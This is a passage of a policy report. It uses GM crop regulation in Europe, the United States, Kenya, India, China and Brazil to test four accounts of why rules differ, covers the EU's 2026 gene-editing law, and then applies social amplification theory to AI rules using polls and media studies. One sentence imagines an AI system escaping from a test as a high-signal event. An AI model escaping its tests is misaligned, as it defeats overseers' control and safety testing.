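Shoppers' reactions cannot explain the 1990 directive, which the European Commission had proposed in 1988, according to Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026). Alarm within a much smaller group might. *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us* (Mohorčich, 2018) describes how critics of the technology developed a shared case against it at international conferences from the 1980s. Defenders of the Order account could cite these critics, but the critics were active on both sides of the Atlantic, and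 the United States settled on light rules in 1986. The Order account therefore does not explain why European governments listened to them more.

The halt in approvals fits the Order and Amplification accounts better, since approvals stopped about a year and a half after the soybeans arrived. But if growing alarm caused the halt, the governments that pushed hardest for it should be those whose publics had turned most sharply against GM food. As a rough check, the table averages the 1996 and 1999 Eurobarometer figures that Mohorčich reprints, grouping countries by what their governments did in June 1999 and counting each country equally. As before, the percentages cover only people with one of the three common sets of opinions.

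| Position in June 1999 | Opposed to GM food, 1996 | Opposed, 1999 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would have new authorisations suspended | 47% | 66% | 19 points |
| Would authorise nothing until safety was demonstrated | 38% | 46% | 8 points |
| Signed neither statement | 29% | 47% | 18 points |

Opposition grew about as much in Britain, Portugal and Ireland, which signed nothing, as in the five countries that wanted a suspension. Governments' positions matched the level of opposition in 1996 more closely than its later growth. In Austria, the first country to ban an approved GM maize, 69% were already opposed in 1996, and that figure barely changed afterwards. With only fifteen countries, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that governments responded more to existing hostility than to the wave of coverage that followed.

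### American alarms that changed little

If the Order account is right, alarm in the United States should have led to strict rules when it came before any benefit, but perhaps not when it came afterwards. The Amplification account predicts stricter rules whenever the press, campaigners and disagreements among experts make a risk seem larger. Under the other two accounts, alarm may not lead to strict rules, either because those who would lose from a restriction are powerful or because no official procedure turns alarm into a ban.

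The 1970s are the clearest case of harm before benefit. Paul Berg, the biochemist who first joined DNA from two viruses, gave up a plan to put the result into bacteria because he feared that the bacteria might spread to people. After the Asilomar conference, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in June 1976. That summer, Harvard University's plan for a laboratory for the riskier experiments caused a dispute in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings, and in July the city council stopped such work and then asked a board of residents from outside the field to review it. The board recommended letting the research proceed with a few safeguards beyond the federal ones, and the council wrote these into a city ordinance in February 1977. Members of Congress introduced bills to regulate the research nationally, but none became law, and by the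 end of the decade the NIH was loosening its guidelines.

The most alarming moment in the technology's early history came years before anyone could buy a product made with it, and it led to a local ban of about seven months. Such a short ban is hard to explain with the simple version of the Order account. It fits the narrower version drawn from the history of insulin, in which early alarm has lasting effects only if the rules stop people from gathering further evidence. The Cambridge council had a way to end its ban because it had asked a particular group of people for an answer.

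The monarch butterfly scare came after American farmers had adopted GM crops. In May 1999, three Cornell University scientists reported in a one-page letter to *Nature* that 11 of 25 monarch larvae (44%) died within four days when fed milkweed leaves dusted with pollen from insect-resistant maize. The scientists called for more data, but McInerney, Bird and Nucci (2004) found in *The Flow of Scientific Knowledge from Lab to the Lay Public* that the press presented the result as settled fact. Five press releases accompanied the letter, two of them from campaign groups, and protesters adopted the butterfly as a symbol. McInerney and her colleagues interpreted this as social amplification, with all the properties that Kasperson and colleagues had listed in 1988.

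The two governments reacted differently to the same 11 larvae. Within days the European Commission froze a pending application for another insect-resistant maize. In the United States the EPA left the maize on the market and told the companies to supply more data. In 2001 a group of field studies concluded that monarch larvae are rarely exposed to enough of the pollen to be harmed, and the EPA renewed its approvals that October.

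StarLink was a more serious failure, because a regulator had already identified the risk. The EPA had approved this maize only for animal feed and industrial use, since its insecticidal protein might cause allergies. In September 2000 a coalition of campaign groups announced that it had found StarLink in taco shells. Food companies recalled hundreds of products, the developer, Aventis, gave up its licence, and the EPA stopped approving crops for feed unless they were also approved for food. Government scientists tested people who reported allergic reactions and found no evidence that the protein had caused the reactions.

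Coverage rose steeply through both scares. McInerney and colleagues counted 1,513 items on GM food in American newspapers and magazines in 1999, 2,042 in 2000 and 1,115 in 2001. The surge was a good deal smaller than it appears from these totals. "StarLink" was one of the search terms, which inflates the count for 2000, and the September 2001 attacks pushed most other subjects out of the news. In 17 leading newspapers, only 493 of the 1,043 items from the two peak years had a GM term in the headline, opening paragraph or index entry.

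Public opinion changed little. In polls that Mohorčich reports, the share of Americans who said they would be more likely to buy food modified for insect resistance fell from 55% in 1997 to 51% in 1999, then rose to 58% in 2001, the year after the StarLink recall. The law also changed little. In January 2001 the FDA proposed making companies notify it 120 days before selling a new GM food, but never completed the rule. Labelling, the change that shoppers eventually noticed, came much later. According to Wohlers's *Labeling of genetically modified food*, the supermarket chain Whole Foods decided to require labels on all GM products in its stores by 2018. In 2016 Congress passed a national labelling law that overrode a stricter one in Vermont.

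Public alarm in the United States did affect what companies sold. Restaurant chains and caterers told farmers they feared campaigns about GM french fries, and American farmers stopped growing GM potatoes although regulators had approved them. Almost all the GM crops that remained were ones that people eat only after processing or feed to animals.

A defender of the Amplification account can reply that the American signal was weaker than the European one, which is probably true. But the alarm was strong enough to clear taco shells from store shelves, and it did not make American regulation more precautionary. Two other differences seem more important. American farmers already relied on GM seed, so many would have opposed a restriction. Official inaction also had different effects in the two systems. An alarm makes officials reluctant to act, and inaction left approved crops in American fields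 but kept new crops out of European ones.

### Kenya, India, China and Brazil

The four accounts' predictions are sharper outside Europe and the United States. Rules there might depend on the order in which local people encountered harms and benefits, the strength of local campaigns and media coverage, the interests of farmers and exporters, or who has the final say.

Kenya is the best case for the Order account. In September 2012 the French biologist Gilles-Éric Séralini published pictures of rats with large tumours and blamed GM maize and the weedkiller used with it. *The state of the 'GMO' debate* (Evanega, Conrow and colleagues, 2022) cites a study which found that this publication significantly increased risk messaging in Kenyan newspapers. That November the cabinet banned imports of GM food. The journal retracted Séralini's paper a year later, but the ban lasted another nine years,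 until a new government lifted it in October 2022 during the worst drought in forty years. Opponents challenged the decision in court, and judges suspended it while they considered the case. This history fits the Order account because a vivid alleged harm came before any local benefit, the ban outlasted the evidence for it, and it ended when the benefit of cheap maize had become obvious. However, Kenya approved GM cotton for planting in 2019, while it still refused GM food.

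News coverage can change after a regulator's decision, as it did in Ghana. *The evolution of media reportage on GMOs in Ghana* (Gakpo and Baffour-Awuah, 2024) compared stories on three news sites in the 18 months before and after the country approved its first GM crop, an insect-resistant cowpea, in June 2022. Stories mainly about food supply rose from 43% to 67% of the total. Stories mainly about health fell from 11% to 6%, but that was a change from four articles to three, so only the rise in food supply stories means much.

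India approved one crop and blocked another that carried the same inserted gene. Campaigners burned trial plots of insect-resistant cotton in 1998, before any Indian farmer had gained from it. In 2001 officials discovered that farmers in Gujarat were growing an unapproved version, which had survived a heavy bollworm attack, and in March 2002 the government approved GM cotton. It soon covered more than 90% of India's cotton land. The same company then put the gene into aubergine. The official committee approved the aubergine in October 2009, but the environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, held public meetings in seven cities and imposed a moratorium in February 2010. In both cases the alarm came before legal sale, but cotton farmers had already seen the benefit from illegal planting, and almost everyone in India eats aubergine. Ramesh also had the power to overrule the committee. The government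 of Bangladesh approved the same aubergine in 2013, so the plant itself cannot explain the Indian decision.

China is a difficult case for any account in which public opinion drives regulation. Chinese farmers planted GM tobacco in 1992 but gave it up a few years later because foreign cigarette companies feared that smokers would reject it. The government approved GM cotton in 1997 and certified two kinds of insect-resistant rice as safe in 2009, but it never let farmers sell the rice. According to Evanega and colleagues, attitudes turned sharply negative in 2012 after news that researchers had fed GM rice to Chinese children in a nutrition study. By 2016, 47% of people surveyed held a negative view and nearly 14% thought the technology was a form of bioterrorism against China. In 2023 the government nevertheless began approving GM maize and soybeans for commercial planting, because it wanted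 to import less animal feed. Public hostility may have kept GM rice from being grown commercially, but it did not stop the government from approving other crops in which it had a strong interest.

In Brazil, farmers undid the restriction on genetically modified soybeans by planting them illegally. The country's biosafety commission approved herbicide-tolerant soybeans in 1998, but a consumer organisation persuaded a court to block them. Farmers in the south then smuggled in seed from Argentina, which had approved the same soybean in 1996. In 2003 the government let farmers sell a large illegal harvest, and a law of March 2005 permanently legalised the crops. By 2016 Brazil had 27% of the world's GM cropland, second only to the United States. Growing a crop protects it only if the growers can influence the people who make the rules, and Romania's soybean farmers could not do so once their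 country joined the EU.

### What the cross-country statistics add

Evidence from four countries chosen for their interesting histories could support almost any view, so studies of many countries are useful. Two teams of economists have tried to explain why GM rules differ between countries.

Gruère, Carter and Farzin (2009), in *Explaining International Differences in Genetically Modified Food Labeling Policies*, found that production and trade interests played a prominent part in differences in labelling policy. Countries that grew GM crops tended to have less strict labelling. In their working paper covering 108 countries, *Explaining International Differences in Genetically Modified Food Labeling Regulations* (2004), mandatory labelling was more likely in countries that sent a large share of their exported maize, soybeans or rapeseed to the EU, or of their maize to Japan. How much a country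 bought from the United States made no difference. According to a summary of the published results for developing countries by Inf’OGM, a French information service critical of GM crops, trade links and regional influence mattered more than consumer resistance or environmental campaigns.

That comparison is biased against consumer opinion, which was measured less well than exports. Export shares come from customs records, but few countries had surveys of people's willingness to buy GM food, so the economists filled the gaps with averages or a neighbour's figure. In one version, for example, they gave India China's score. A well-measured variable usually predicts better than a badly measured one. Still, the working paper found that countries with lower consumer acceptance were more likely to require labels rather than leave them voluntary, and that countries with active Greenpeace and Friends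 of the Earth campaigns were more likely to have some labelling policy. The campaign data dated from 2003, after many governments had decided, so some of the campaigns may have come after the policies.

Vigani and Olper (2012), in *GMO Standards, Endogenous Policy and the Market for Information*, scored the strictness of 60 countries' rules on approval, risk assessment, labelling, tracing and the separation of GM from other crops, along with membership of two international agreements. They added up the points and rescaled the total from 0 to 1. The United States scored 0.35 and the EU countries averaged 0.69. Within the EU, Austria and Italy scored 0.75 and Spain 0.60. Exporters such as Argentina, Brazil and Canada had mild rules, and most developing countries scored near the bottom.

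Vigani and Olper's explanatory variables included export markets, tariffs, farmland per person, the share of land under GM and organic crops, the size of the rural population, democracy, political donations and the ownership of newspapers and television. Because lax rules and GM planting encourage each other, they also estimated each country's GM area from its area of similar crops with no GM varieties, such as sorghum and sunflower. In the published version, for 55 countries, Vigani and Olper (2013) found that the structure of farming and the quality of institutions mattered, and they identified public or private ownership of the mass media as an important driver. They had expected private media to increase demand for strict rules in rich countries by reporting more food scares, which attract an audience.

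This is the best statistical support for the Amplification account, but it is indirect because it uses media ownership as a stand-in for what newspapers printed about GM food. The index also measures written rules, so a government that published full guidelines for growing GM maize beside other maize scored higher than one that published none, even though several EU governments kept GM maize out of their fields by not publishing any.

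Both teams found that trade matters, and Vigani, Raimondi and Olper (2010), in *GMO Regulations, International Trade and the Imperialism of Standards*, estimated how much. Countries with different GM rules traded less with each other, and the estimated loss of trade was four times as large once the economists accounted for trade's effect on the rules. They inferred that large importers dictate rules to developing countries. If so, many strict rules outside Europe are copies of European ones and do not separately confirm any account of local alarm. None of these studies has data on when people first heard of a harm or a benefit, so none tests the Order account.

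### How edited plants fell under the old law

Finally, the accounts differ on how long a precautionary regime lasts. The Order account predicts that it will last until people see benefits that the regime keeps from them. If regulation follows amplified public worry, rules should loosen as that worry fades. The Interest account predicts that rules will loosen when a strong enough group wants them to, and the Institution account predicts that they will loosen when someone can assemble the votes.

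Gene editing changes a plant's DNA at a chosen point, often using CRISPR-Cas9, and can do so without leaving a foreign gene behind. The result can be identical to a natural mutation. The EU's 2001 directive kept the old exemption for mutagenesis, and French farming and environmental groups, including Confédération Paysanne, went to court over whether it covered newer methods. On 25 July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that it did not. A breeder could therefore sell a plant with a random mutation caused by radiation, but needed full authorisation for the same mutation made with CRISPR.

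Authorisation was close to impossible for gene-edited plants because the law required a laboratory method for identifying the modified plant, and no test can distinguish an edited mutation from an identical natural one. The strictness came entirely from a definition that ministers had written in 1990 for a different technique. European shoppers had not encountered edited food, so this lock-in did not depend on public opinion.

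Undoing this will have taken ten years by the time the new rules apply. In November 2019 the member states asked the Commission for a study, which found in April 2021 that the existing law was not fit for such plants. The Commission proposed a new law on 5 July 2023. In 2024 the European Parliament supported easier rules but wanted edited products labelled and patents on them banned. The governments then spent much of their time on patents. Denmark, which chaired the ministers' meetings in late 2025, brokered a deal that December. Parliament and the governments adopted the law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1388, on 17 June 2026. According to the European Commission, it entered into force on 16 July 2026 and will apply from 17 July 2028.

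The European Union's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) creates two categories. Category 1 covers plants whose changes could also arise in nature or through ordinary breeding, within limits on the size and number of changes. Meunier (2026), in *The deregulation of the GMO/NGT adopted in Strasbourg* for Inf'OGM, puts the maximum at 40 changes for soybeans and 120 for wheat. Once national authorities have verified that a plant belongs in category 1, it needs no risk assessment or authorisation, and only its seed carries a label. Category 2 plants, which have more complex changes, still need authorisation, risk assessment and labels, and a government can ban their cultivation.

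Lawmakers eased the rules for a new technique but not for the products that had caused the original dispute. A plant with a gene from a species it could not breed with stays under the 2001 directive, and lawmakers wrote in the regulation's preamble that there is "no indication" that those requirements need adapting. Category 1 also excludes edited plants that tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide. Nearly all first-generation GM crops had at least one of those two traits.

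### What had changed by 2026

The Order account would explain the loosening of the rules by a change in perceived benefit. The preamble lists plants that resist disease, tolerate drought or need less fertiliser, and press reports mentioned low-gluten wheat. These promises are more appealing than cheaper weed control, but European shoppers had not eaten the wheat, and the industry had also promised in the 1990s that GM crops would feed the world. The rules loosened before the benefits were visible, which should not happen under the lock-in version of the Order account.

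Fading alarm explains the record better, but only in part. Europeans became much less worried about GM ingredients during the 2010s. Evanega and colleagues, who work for a group that supports agricultural biotechnology, also found that English-language social media posts about GM crops fell by 82% between 2018 and 2020, though the pandemic may have displaced some of them. Press articles more than doubled over the same period. Shoppers still almost never encountered GM food, so people did not need reassuring experience to stop worrying. A restriction can hold back good news about a technology, but it also gives campaigners less to campaign about. However, people also became less worried about the older GM crops, and the rules for those crops did not change.

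Interests did change. Farmers had mostly stayed out of the fight in 1999, but Copa and Cogeca, which together represent European farmers and farm cooperatives, called the law a "landmark decision", according to Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament*. Bayer, Syngenta and Corteva had long wanted plants judged by their characteristics instead of the method used to produce them, according to AgNavigator's *EU embraces ‘product-based’ gene editing rules* (2026). Ministers stressed competitiveness and reducing dependence on outside suppliers. Opponents also won concessions that closely matched their interests. For example, organic farmers kept a ban on edited plants in organic production.

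Difficulty of enforcement was another cause, and it gets too little attention. Inspectors can test a shipment for a foreign gene, so they can enforce the old rules at a port. They cannot test for an edit that is identical to a natural mutation, so as other countries began to grow edited crops, Europe's rule bound its own breeders but barely affected importers. This is a better explanation than either benefits or fading fear for where lawmakers drew the line.

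The vote in the Council of the EU, the body in which ministers meet, was close. Its minutes show that on 21 April 2026 Croatia, Hungary, Austria, Romania, Slovenia and Slovakia voted against the law, while Belgium, Bulgaria and Germany abstained. These nine countries have about a third of the EU's population. A law needs the support of governments representing at least 65% of the population, and abstentions don't count as support, so the law would have failed if one more country the size of Greece had abstained. In Parliament, by contrast, the procedure helped the law, because an amendment at that stage needed 361 votes, a majority of all 720 members whether present or not. Meunier reports that some amendments fell just short.

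All five governments that had demanded a suspension in 1999 supported the 2026 law, so a country's position on these crops can evidently change. Of the six that opposed it, only Austria had been in the EU in 1999. The Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques* (2026) records Austria's familiar objections about precaution, labelling and freedom of choice, along with a newer one about patents. Romania voted no even though its farmers had earlier grown GM soybeans for years, so experience of the benefits did not guarantee support. In the European Parliament, the Patriots, a right-wing group, said they still opposed GM organisms but voted for edited plants, which they described as something entirely different.

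England passed its own law on edited plants in 2023, after Britain had left the EU. According to *EU approves New Genomic Techniques for plants* (Brunton, 2026), the law's central test, like the EU's, is whether the change could have arisen naturally or through traditional breeding. England did not need a qualified majority of governments, so it had working rules for plants while the EU was still negotiating.

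In 1992 the federation of European consumer organisations told the Commission that a faster procedure might follow for some products once there was enough experience with assessments. A faster procedure came 34 years later, for products made with a different technique. The table compares the four accounts with the evidence in this section.

| Account | Law and halt in Europe | American alarms | Other countries | Lasting rules |
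|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Fits the halt, not the 1990 law | Fails in the 1970s, fits 1999–2000 if farmers' gains count | Fits Kenya, fits India only in part; statistics do not test it | Fits the old GM crops, not the easing for edited plants |
| Amplification | Fits the halt, but rising opposition does not match governments' positions | Coverage surged and the law barely moved | Fits Kenya; media ownership gives indirect support; China fits poorly | Worry faded and the old rules stayed |
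| Interest | Weak on the 1990 law | Fits, since farmers already relied on the crops | Strongest in the statistics; fits Brazil | Fits the support for the 2026 law |
| Institution | Fits both | Fits, since inaction left crops on sale | Fits the Indian minister's veto and China's approvals | Fits the slow change and the close vote |

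## What social amplification research predicts for AI rules

Researchers applied the social amplification account to GM crops largely in retrospect. Governments are still writing their rules for AI, so researchers can use the account to make predictions now and check them against what governments do. Evidence from GM crops can inform these predictions only where the two technologies are alike.

Most of the current argument is about generative AI, software that learns from huge amounts of text, images and code and can write, draw, program or hold a conversation. The American company OpenAI made it famous with the chatbot ChatGPT, released in late 2022.

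### How far the comparison with GM crops holds

*Genetically Modified Organisms: A Precautionary Tale for AI Governance* opens by describing an unnamed technology that could be either genetically modified crops or AI. It was developed with American public money and mostly by American companies, and most scientists and policy elites consider it safe. Some commentators warn that careless or malicious uses could cause a planet-wide catastrophe, and science fiction has long portrayed it as a villain.

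The similarity is weaker once a product goes on sale, because more than a billion people use AI themselves. In an Ipsos (2026) survey for Google, more than half of respondents in 20 of 21 countries had used an AI application in the previous twelve months. A government that banned chatbots would take away a tool many of its voters use, much as a ban on GM soybeans would have hurt American farmers by 2000.

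That protects only the systems people already have. A rule against training a more powerful model would take nothing off anyone's phone, and people would lose only benefits they had been promised. Such a rule would resemble Europe's halt on new GM crops, which took away nothing shoppers could see. People who use AI also don't necessarily like it. YouGov, another polling company, had found by 2023 that people who used AI tools more often were also more worried about AI.

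States also compete over AI, which politicians in Washington and elsewhere often describe as a race with China. Governments supported their biotechnology companies in the 1990s, but GM maize had little bearing on national power. The competition over AI gives governments, which are amplification stations themselves, a reason to play down its risks. One country can also do less on its own about AI. Austria could keep GM maize out of its fields, but a dangerous model trained in another country could still affect Austrians.

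The possible harms of AI are larger than those of GM crops, and experts disagree about them more. By the time GM crops went on sale, most scientists no longer shared the early fears about recombinant DNA. In 2023, by contrast, AI researchers and technology leaders signed an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, and the European Commission declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Public disputes between experts are among the things that amplify a risk in the framework, so AI starts with a source of amplification that GM crops mostly lacked. The alleged harms of AI range from fake images and lost jobs to the end of humanity, and a rule that deals with one may do nothing about the others.

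American biotechnology companies spent over $140 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2003, and AI companies were probably spending at a lower rate in 2023. But by 2026 a single campaign fund aligned with OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz held $125 million, and 3,570 registered federal lobbyists worked on AI. Money and lobbyists alone do not settle who will win, since European campaigners against genetically modified crops beat a richer industry in 1999. But they won largely by frightening supermarkets, which had little to lose by dropping the product. AI companies sell directly to users, or to businesses that expect to save money, and it is hard to think of an intermediary in a similar position.

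### Five inferences from the framework

Kasperson and colleagues wrote in 2022 that their framework does not predict social outcomes. The five predictions in the table are therefore this report's inferences from steps in the framework, supported in places by the evidence on GM crops.

| Inference about AI rules | Step it comes from | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Rules follow what an event seems to reveal, more than the number of people it hurts | Signal value | Deadly but familiar accidents lead to more new rules than harmless events that suggest nobody is in control |
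| Worry falls when coverage falls, but lost belief in the benefits lasts | Heavy coverage enlarges a risk | People's belief in the benefits recovers soon after a scare |
| Vivid harms with someone to blame come under rules before diffuse ones | Stations select and dramatise signals | Lawmakers deal with lost skills or overreliance before fake sexual images |
| Rules are lighter where people feel the benefits and trusted bodies play the risk down | Attenuation | The most enthusiastic countries adopt the strictest rules |
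| Restrictions spread to related targets | Ripple effects | Rules stay confined to the product that caused the alarm |

The most distinctive prediction, based on signal value, is that an AI system that escapes from a test and hurts nobody may change the rules far more than a fatal car crash caused by a faulty sensor. The reasoning becomes circular if researchers decide that an event had high signal value because new rules followed it. They could avoid this by using the list of high-signal events that Kasperson and colleagues drew up in 1988 to sort AI events before knowing how lawmakers responded.

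The evidence for the prediction about worry and benefits is narrower, because it relies on Frewer's British surveys from 1999, whose respondents had only heard that GM food would be useful. People who use a chatbot every week can judge its usefulness for themselves. A scare is therefore more likely to do lasting damage to belief in benefits that AI companies promise for later, such as new medicines, than to belief that a chatbot can help write a letter.

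AI-generated sexual images of a real child have an identifiable victim, and people can blame the person who ordered them and the company that supplied the program. The slow loss of a skill that people have stopped practising, like radon seeping into a house, gives journalists no particular day on which to report it. Social amplification research therefore predicts that the first kind of harm will prompt rules more readily than the second. Wilson's argument about organised losers leads to the same prediction, because victims of a vivid harm are easier to organise. If the prediction comes true, it will support the Interest account as much as the Amplification account.

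The framework supports the prediction about lighter rules only where it concerns trusted bodies playing down a risk. The part about benefits comes from the psychological experiments on risk and benefit and the Eurobarometer results on medicines. Reassurance from people the public distrusts can backfire, as Tony Blair's did on GM food.

Ripple effects can reach a technology through people's fears or through the wording of a law. Gene-edited plants came under Europe's GM rules because of how those rules were worded. Britain's Online Safety Act shows how a rule can extend beyond a vivid case. Part of the background to the Act was the death of a teenager, Molly Russell, which a coroner attributed partly to the negative effects of online content. The Act covers far more than what she saw, and ministers can add to it.

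Opposition to data centres, which house the computers that run AI models, might be a ripple from worry about AI. In 2026, more than 800 community groups in 49 American states were organising against data centre projects, and a Gallup poll in May found that seven in ten Americans opposed having one nearby. However, residents mostly complain about water, electricity bills and noise, as they would about an aluminium smelter. A poll could test whether worry about AI adds to the opposition by asking whether people would object less if the same building stored bank records.

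### Where people see more benefit than harm

Perceived benefit, perceived risk and trust differ widely between regions. Ipsos asks people in each country it surveys about the same statements on AI, so its figures are the easiest to compare. It interviewed 23,532 adults in 32 countries online between 20 March and 3 April 2026, and the Malaysian newspaper Malay Mail (2026) reported the results. The newest comparable figures on trust come from the 2025 round, which Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reproduces.

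| Place | AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, 2026 | AI products make me excited, 2026 | I trust my government to regulate AI responsibly, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 85% | 83% | No figure |
| Malaysia | 70% | 70% | 73% |
| Average of all countries surveyed | 55% | 51% | 54% |
| Western Europe | 44% | 38% | From 39% in Britain to 55% in Spain |
| United States | 38% | 33% | 31% |

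In 1999, Americans were much more likely than Europeans to call GM food useful. Americans are now slightly less likely than western Europeans to see a net benefit in AI, although American companies lead the industry. The survey questions differ, so the sizes of the two gaps are not comparable, but the reversal is useful for testing the accounts. If governments simply followed their publics, the United States should now regulate AI at least as strictly as Western Europe does, and both should be stricter than China. The Institution account would still predict more precaution from the EU than from the United States, whatever Americans think.

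Opinion has also moved within regions. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI rose by 12 percentage points in Germany and 10 in France. The average across countries rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025 and fell back to 55% in 2026, though Ipsos changed the set of countries. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that almost as many people are nervous about AI as are excited by it, and that often the same people feel both.

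The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, instead asks whether people are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Its *How People Around the World View AI*, a survey of 25 countries published in October 2025, reports medians of 34% more concerned, 42% equally both and 16% more excited. About half of adults were more concerned in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece. The lowest shares of more concerned adults were 16% in South Korea and 19% in India, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025).

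Lasting national caution does not seem to explain these numbers. Greece and Italy were among the five countries that pressed hardest for the halt on GM crops, but Brazil, a major grower of GM crops, does not fit that pattern, and neither does Australia. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI has also changed too quickly to reflect a fixed national character. It rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026, when Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults.

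AI experts are more optimistic than the American public about AI's effects on work and medicine. In 2024, Pew surveyed 5,410 adults and 1,013 AI experts about the next twenty years. Among the experts, 73% expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs and 84% on medical care, compared with 23% and 44% of the public. Neither group was optimistic about elections or personal relationships. The experts are therefore sending the public a favourable signal about work and medicine that most people do not accept, as European scientists did about GM food.

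Trust in government affects whether officials can play down a risk. Singaporeans (81%) and Indonesians (76%) had the most confidence that their governments would regulate AI responsibly, and Americans had the least. Under this framework, an official in Singapore who says a system is safe will probably reassure people, while the same statement from an American official may have little effect or even cause suspicion. But lawmakers can't tell from low trust alone what to do, because a voter who distrusts the government may want strict rules for companies or may not want that government writing any rules at all.

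Measured trust depends a good deal on question wording. When Pew asked Americans whether they trusted their country to regulate AI "effectively", 44% did and 47% did not. The trusting share was 13 points higher than in the Ipsos survey. Pew also found that a median of 53% across countries trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Within the EU, Germans and the Dutch were among the most likely to trust the EU on this, and Greeks and Italians among the least likely.

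The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG asked 48,340 people in 47 countries about AI at work. Over 80% of employees in India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia used it regularly, compared with about half in most of Europe and North America. Trust in AI also tended to be higher in those five countries. This fits the idea that use and a favourable opinion go together, but the survey cannot show which came first. Its online samples also overrepresented young, urban and educated people in poorer countries.

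These surveys are limited evidence about support for safety rules. In the one for Google, 58% of people thought it more important to advance science, medicine and other fields through AI than to protect affected industries through regulation, and 41% thought the opposite. Support for advancing science was higher in France (65%) and Germany (63%) than in the United States (53%), and most people in India preferred protection. But the question was about protecting industries, so someone who wants a dangerous model tested before release could pick either answer. A 2025 survey of all 50 American states measured views on regulation more directly. It found that 41% of people feared federal regulation of AI would not go far enough and 27% feared it would go too far, with little difference between parties. In the 30 countries Ipsos surveyed in 2025, 79% thought companies should have to disclose their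 use of AI. AI companies have less reason to fear a label than European food manufacturers had, since so many people already seek out AI products.

### What newspapers emphasised, and whether readers followed

Surveys describe opinion but don't show how it formed. In *How Generative AI Went From Innovation to Risk*, Kim and Jung (2025) applied the social amplification framework to South Korea, where 69% of people get their news through search engines and news aggregators. They used Naver, the largest portal, to collect 56,468 articles about generative AI that 115 outlets published between January 2023 and June 2024. They also collected up to ten reader comments per article, choosing those with the most likes minus dislikes, for a total of 68,393.

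A language model sorted the text into topics. The six largest topics in the articles were about business and technology, such as robots, companies adopting AI, the chipmakers Samsung and Hynix, and the stock market. The largest topic in the comments was short selling, which is betting that a share price will fall. Other topics in the comments included smartphones, the regulation of games, and losses on cryptocurrency.

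Kim and Jung then measured how closely each topic matched 22 risks that earlier researchers had defined. They turned the text and the definitions into vectors, or lists of numbers, and calculated the cosine similarity between them, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. They treated 0.5 as the lowest meaningful score.

| Rank | News articles | Reader comments |
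|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cybersecurity (0.576) | Misuse (0.507) |
| 2 | Misuse (0.558) | Industry disruption (0.506) |
| 3 | Industry disruption (0.518) | Governance (0.492) |
| 4 | Governance (0.510) | Labour market (0.483) |
| 5 | Hallucination, meaning false output (0.508) | Leakage of sensitive information (0.482) |

Kim and Jung concluded that the media amplified risk, but that the amplification stayed largely within particular stations because readers did not adopt the newspapers' priorities. The first claim is less well supported than the second, because cosine similarity shows only that two texts are about similar things. A sentence praising a new security product would also score well on cybersecurity. Kim and Jung acknowledge that they had no fully objective measure of how far a risk was amplified. They also write that neither group paid much attention to the risks at the top of the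 government's guidelines, although the first two, hallucination and leakage, both appear in the table.

Newspaper coverage of AI grew steadily in these eighteen months, with sudden bursts, yet readers' most popular comments were often about money. South Korea also had the smallest share of worried people in Pew's survey a year later. Both findings count against the idea that more coverage alone produces alarm, and they agree with the results of the five-country focus groups on GM crops.

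Coverage can also differ in which harms it reports. For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language articles from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to select the articles that reported negative effects of AI, which left 12,385, and to sort those effects into seven categories from an MIT catalogue of AI risks. The model's answers agreed closely with the researchers' on a sample of 300 that they had sorted by hand. The table gives four of the categories as a share of each country's articles, and an article can count in more than one.

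| Country | Social, economic and environmental harm | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% | 19.5% |
| Britain | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% | 18.4% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% | 21.9% |
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% | 18.9% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% | 16.4% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% | 15.4% |

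The category that includes overreliance on AI and the loss of human control over decisions received the least coverage everywhere, appearing in 9.3% of all the articles. This supports one step in the reasoning behind the prediction about vivid harms, that stations pass on less about harms that build up slowly. But privacy and security also drew little coverage, even though a data breach has a date, victims and a company to blame.

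American outlets differed from each other as much as the countries did. Right-wing outlets mentioned malicious use in 43.1% of their articles and discrimination in 36.1%, compared with 36.2% and 24.9% for left-wing outlets. The two sides also meant different things by the same risk. Some right-wing outlets wrote about governments misusing AI to "make AI woke", while left-wing ones worried that it would spread far-right conspiracy theories. On the safety of AI systems, left-wing outlets wrote about weak safeguards and right-wing ones about the possible destruction of humanity. Americans of both parties may therefore agree that regulation does not go far enough but disagree about what a law should stop. British campaigning newspapers in 1999, by contrast, mostly agreed in wanting a halt to GM food.

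The study has gaps that limit comparisons between regions. It covers neither China nor any EU country. The researchers could download only 17.5% of the articles they wanted, partly because of paywalls, and almost two-thirds of the articles about harms came from American outlets. They also measured the mix of harms rather than the amount of coverage, so a country with ten alarming stories could look the same as one with ten thousand.

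### What a frightening message changes

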